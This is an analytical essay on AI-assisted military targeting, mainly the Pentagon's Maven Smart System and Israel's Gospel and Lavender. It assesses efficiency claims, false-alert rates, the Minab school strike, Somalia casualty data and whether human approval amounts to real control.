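The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes algorithms trained on drone and satellite imagery to detect people, vehicles and other objects, and a Palantir platform, the Maven Smart System, that shows those detections on one display with radar, satellite and text reports. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took its place.

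The algorithms help find, fix and track targets. For the targeting step, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how users put together a strike plan in one program by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. A person still formally decides on each strike.

American officials first confirmed AI's role in particular strikes after raids on Iraq in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped to identify where threats might be. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those raids, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

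Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. Palantir won a contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official (quoted in Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard has put it in its modernisation plan (Harper 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

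Many of these users never choose a target. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. The user count therefore shows how widely the platform is used, but not how much targeting depends on it.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

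The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from the report Pfaff cites, Emelia Probasco's 2024 CSET report on the XVIII Airborne Corps. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Taken literally, that is a hundredfold reduction in labour.

The two groups worked under different conditions. The 2003 group worked day and night for weeks, against an enemy who was shooting back, and with real aircraft that broke down or ran short of fuel. A cell of 20 working around the clock in three shifts would need 60 people. Networks, digital maps and guided weapons also improved greatly between the two dates.

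The comparison also depends on who is counted. Maven needs engineers, people who label training images, and analysts elsewhere who keep the target databases current. Nobody has published a full count of these people. If, for illustration, 200 of them supported the cell of 20, and the figure of 2,000 already included everyone who did similar work in 2003, the saving would still be large, at about ninefold.

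Finally, the comparison measures how much work the cell got through and provides little evidence of how many targets were right. Some targeting staff, such as lawyers and specialists in civilian harm, are there to slow the work down, so a headquarters that removes them will look more efficient until it makes a serious mistake.

### False alerts when targets are rare

When real targets are rare, a smaller share of alerts is correct, as with launchers hidden among decoys. Suppose software examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets, and it finds 90 percent of the real ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950. It will raise 45 true alerts and about 48 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alerts will be wrong.

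The same software does far better or worse if the number of real targets changes:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8 percent |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49 percent |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95 percent |

The bottom row resembles an attack on an armoured division in open desert, and the top row a counter-insurgency campaign in which a handful of fighters drive the same pickup trucks as everyone else. Checking alerts helps in both cases. If reviewers threw out 80 percent of the false alerts in the middle row and kept all the true ones, about 17 percent of the remaining alerts would be false. But reviewers can do this only if they have information that distinguishes a fighter's truck from a farmer's, which better image recognition may not provide.

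Published accuracy figures for Maven are too crude to estimate how many of its alerts are false. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, written for Military Times, Livingstone (2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models are probably better. But estimating how many alerts are false would require the rate of missed targets, the rate of false alarms and the share of objects that are real targets, and a single accuracy percentage gives none of these.

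Software can also detect a vehicle correctly and still lead forces to attack the wrong people. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, writes that the algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost his right arm, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

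If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander then had another decision to make in the middle of a raid, with little time to find out who was inside.

### The tempo of the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which he called "using AI at scale".

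These totals imply an average of about 340 targets a day. The pace fell from roughly 460 a day over the first 12 days to 290 a day over the other 26. The slowdown would make sense if the staff began with a list of fixed sites prepared over years and later had to find new or moving ones. It also suggests that the pace depended on aircraft, missiles and the number of targets worth hitting, as well as on the software that produced targets.

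Accounts differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference may be partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once somebody approves it, but it matters for responsibility. Neither account gives the number of suggestions that were new to the staff.

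No official has published how many of the 13,000 targets the staff would have found without Maven, how many recommendations officers rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. Stanley's figure is good evidence that a force using Maven can strike at this pace, but without those numbers it is only weak evidence that Maven made the pace possible.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same totals and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

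The building was once part of a neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016. American officials told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that Central Command officers had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

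At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) ("Pentagon investigators: a series of American errors led to the strike on an Iranian primary school"), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The people preparing the strike did not see the analyst's record.

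The evidence for AI's role comes from unnamed people whom Bloomberg interviewed about the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven then listed it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

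Sources also disagree about whether the software gave a warning. According to CCTV's summary, officials said some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true. An alert that a file is old is less alarming than one that a military building now has a playground, and staff who see age alerts on hundreds of files may learn to dismiss them.

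Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry. Both statements are consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which people made the decisions but trusted the software too much, an error known as automation bias.

No one has established that the Minab strike depended on Maven. The false label was in the database before the software read it, so staff working by hand might have made the same mistake. A similar mistake occurred in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show the embassy at its new address. To settle the question, investigators would need to know whether the school was on strike lists drawn up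 before Maven, who opened the file, and how long they looked at it.

Lack of time is a poor excuse for this kind of error, because the school was a fixed site and the wall had stood for about ten years. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare old and new satellite images of a site, 42 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift. A force that planned the war in advance could have assigned that many. Semafor reports that some specialists make such comparisons, but that it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

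The official inquiry has moved slowly. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that leaders had delayed ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The same month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported demands in Congress for the inquiry's findings. By late October the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a date, so public knowledge of AI's role still rests on leaks.

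### Israel's target-generating systems

Israel's army has said more in public than the American army about using software to produce targets, and its former officers have said more in private. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. The army also described such a system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), on its website in November 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on.

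In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, for identifying suspected militants. His report, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said a check of a sample had found it correct about 90 percent of the time. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

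The army disputed this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets legal and military rules.

If the officers are right about both figures, an error rate of 10 percent on 37,000 names means 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Unlike the 5 percent in the illustration above, this rate already applies to the people flagged, so it needs no correction for how rare militants are. How many of those 3,700 people the army attacked depends on the checks that followed, and the two accounts conflict about those checks. The officers' testimony is detailed and consistent with the army's pride in its speed, but outsiders cannot inspect it. The army's denial is just as hard to check, because the army has published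 neither the system's error rate nor the number of names its analysts rejected.

Software was also only one of several things that changed between the wars of 2014 and 2023. The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or nearly 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it struck 5,000 to 6,000, or 100 to 120 a day. But in 2023 Israel was responding to the Hamas attack of 7 October and used far more force, and Abraham's sources said commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. A slower staff working under the same limit would also have killed many civilians.

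An Israeli official reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in the war against Iran by 11 March. Five people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer said Israel's forces were by then using Maven as well.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The United States has fought the insurgent group al-Shabaab in Somalia for almost two decades, largely with drones and special forces. In December 2017, according to Manson's book, it brought Maven to Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

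*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
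|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Maven could still have contributed to the deaths from additional strikes, because finding more targets is one of its purposes, and Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes is consistent with that purpose.

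The higher toll per strike is uncertain because it rests on small counts, about nine of 64 strikes (1 in 7) and about 31 of 153 (1 in 5). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance even if the risk had not changed. A few very deadly strikes can also shift the number of deaths per strike substantially.

The larger problem is that the United States changed its rules at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration loosened this requirement. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could raise the number of strikes, the toll per strike or both, with or without AI.

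Strikes were already increasing before Maven was introduced in December 2017. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number in the previous year, and nearly all of his first year had passed before Maven's introduction. Simply comparing averages before and after that date would therefore attribute an increase that began earlier to the later period.

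The records are also uneven. A UN analysis described by Horn Diplomat counted 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the United States over nearly the same period, so at least some of the attributions must be in doubt. Airwars' count of civilian deaths has also changed. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, February 2020) reported Airwars' estimate as 71 to 139 civilians killed since 2007, but its new minimum for just four of those years is 104. Airwars has presumably found more cases or reassessed old ones, and if it searched one period more thoroughly than the other, the comparison would be skewed. The official figures can't replace Airwars' count, since the US command for Africa admitted only two civilian deaths in all those years.

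Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the available cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. He concludes more firmly that nothing in the record supports the claim that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm. He is right, and this matters because Palantir told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The record also does not show that Maven increased harm, although the headline in The Intercept suggests that it did.

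The Pentagon could run a much better test with its own records, because it knows which strikes used Maven and could compare them with strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders are becoming less able to make such a comparison. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that the command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia this year, but that in 2025 it stopped publishing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments.

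### More targets and the aims of a campaign

The value of strikes depends on what they contribute to the campaign, but officials present the number of targets struck as an achievement in itself, as American commanders did with the number of enemy killed in Vietnam.

In Somalia, the United States aimed to weaken al-Shabaab. A 2020 report, republished by Somaliland Current as *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, found that the group had still carried out nearly 900 attacks on civilians since the air campaign escalated in 2017, killing almost 2,000 people. The general in charge told the Senate that he saw real progress, though slower than he would like. Al-Shabaab might have done more damage without the strikes, so these figures do not prove that the strikes failed. But the United States was still bombing the group in December 2026, nine years after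 Maven arrived, so faster targeting has not brought a decisive result.

Gaza is a similar case. Israel set out to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. In January 2025, after 15 months of war, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. Most of the hostages who came home alive were freed in negotiated exchanges. The army could not learn from a long list of targets where hostages were, or who would govern Gaza afterwards.

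The most useful assessment of the Iran case comes from Stanley, an official who praises the system. After citing the 13,000 targets, he asked whether the Pentagon had the supply chains to support such a pace "over months, years", and called it a challenge. He said his office is good at using data for tactics, but not yet at connecting supply and procurement to a fight of 90 or 180 days. Critics of the speed argument predict this bottleneck. Once software finds targets faster than factories replace missiles, more targets per day only use up the stockpile sooner, unless the staff also gets better at choosing which targets not to strike.

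No one has published an estimate of how the outcome of any of the three wars would have differed with fewer targets. Before each strike, a planner could at least record its expected effect on the campaign, and later check whether that effect occurred. Maven's display can show that a building is gone, but intelligence analysts have to determine separately whether the enemy needed it.

### Approval and control

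In September 2026 a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She told the commission that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She doubted that someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could recognise when one was wrong and step in before it did harm. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

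Her testimony, as Oliverio reports it, is expert judgment without new measurements, but it fits the reported facts of Minab. A person apparently reviewed and approved that strike, but the review did not prevent it because the reviewers had the same outdated information as the software. Time may matter more when targets move. At the average of 340 targets a day in Iran, a single officer approving every one around the clock would have about four minutes for each. Many officers share the work, so the actual time per target could be far longer, but the Pentagon has not published that figure.

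In November 2026, states at a UN conference in Geneva were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, the definition they use covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so Maven would fall outside it. A treaty with that definition could ban a drone that selects and strikes a truck by itself, without restricting the use of a list of a thousand buildings that people approve as targets without looking at them.

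To show that it is in control, an armed force could publish how often its officers reject the software's recommendations, how long they spend on each one, and what separate sources they consult. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody checks its recommendations. Inspectors could tell which by reviewing a random sample of approved targets with fresh imagery, before the strikes where possible.
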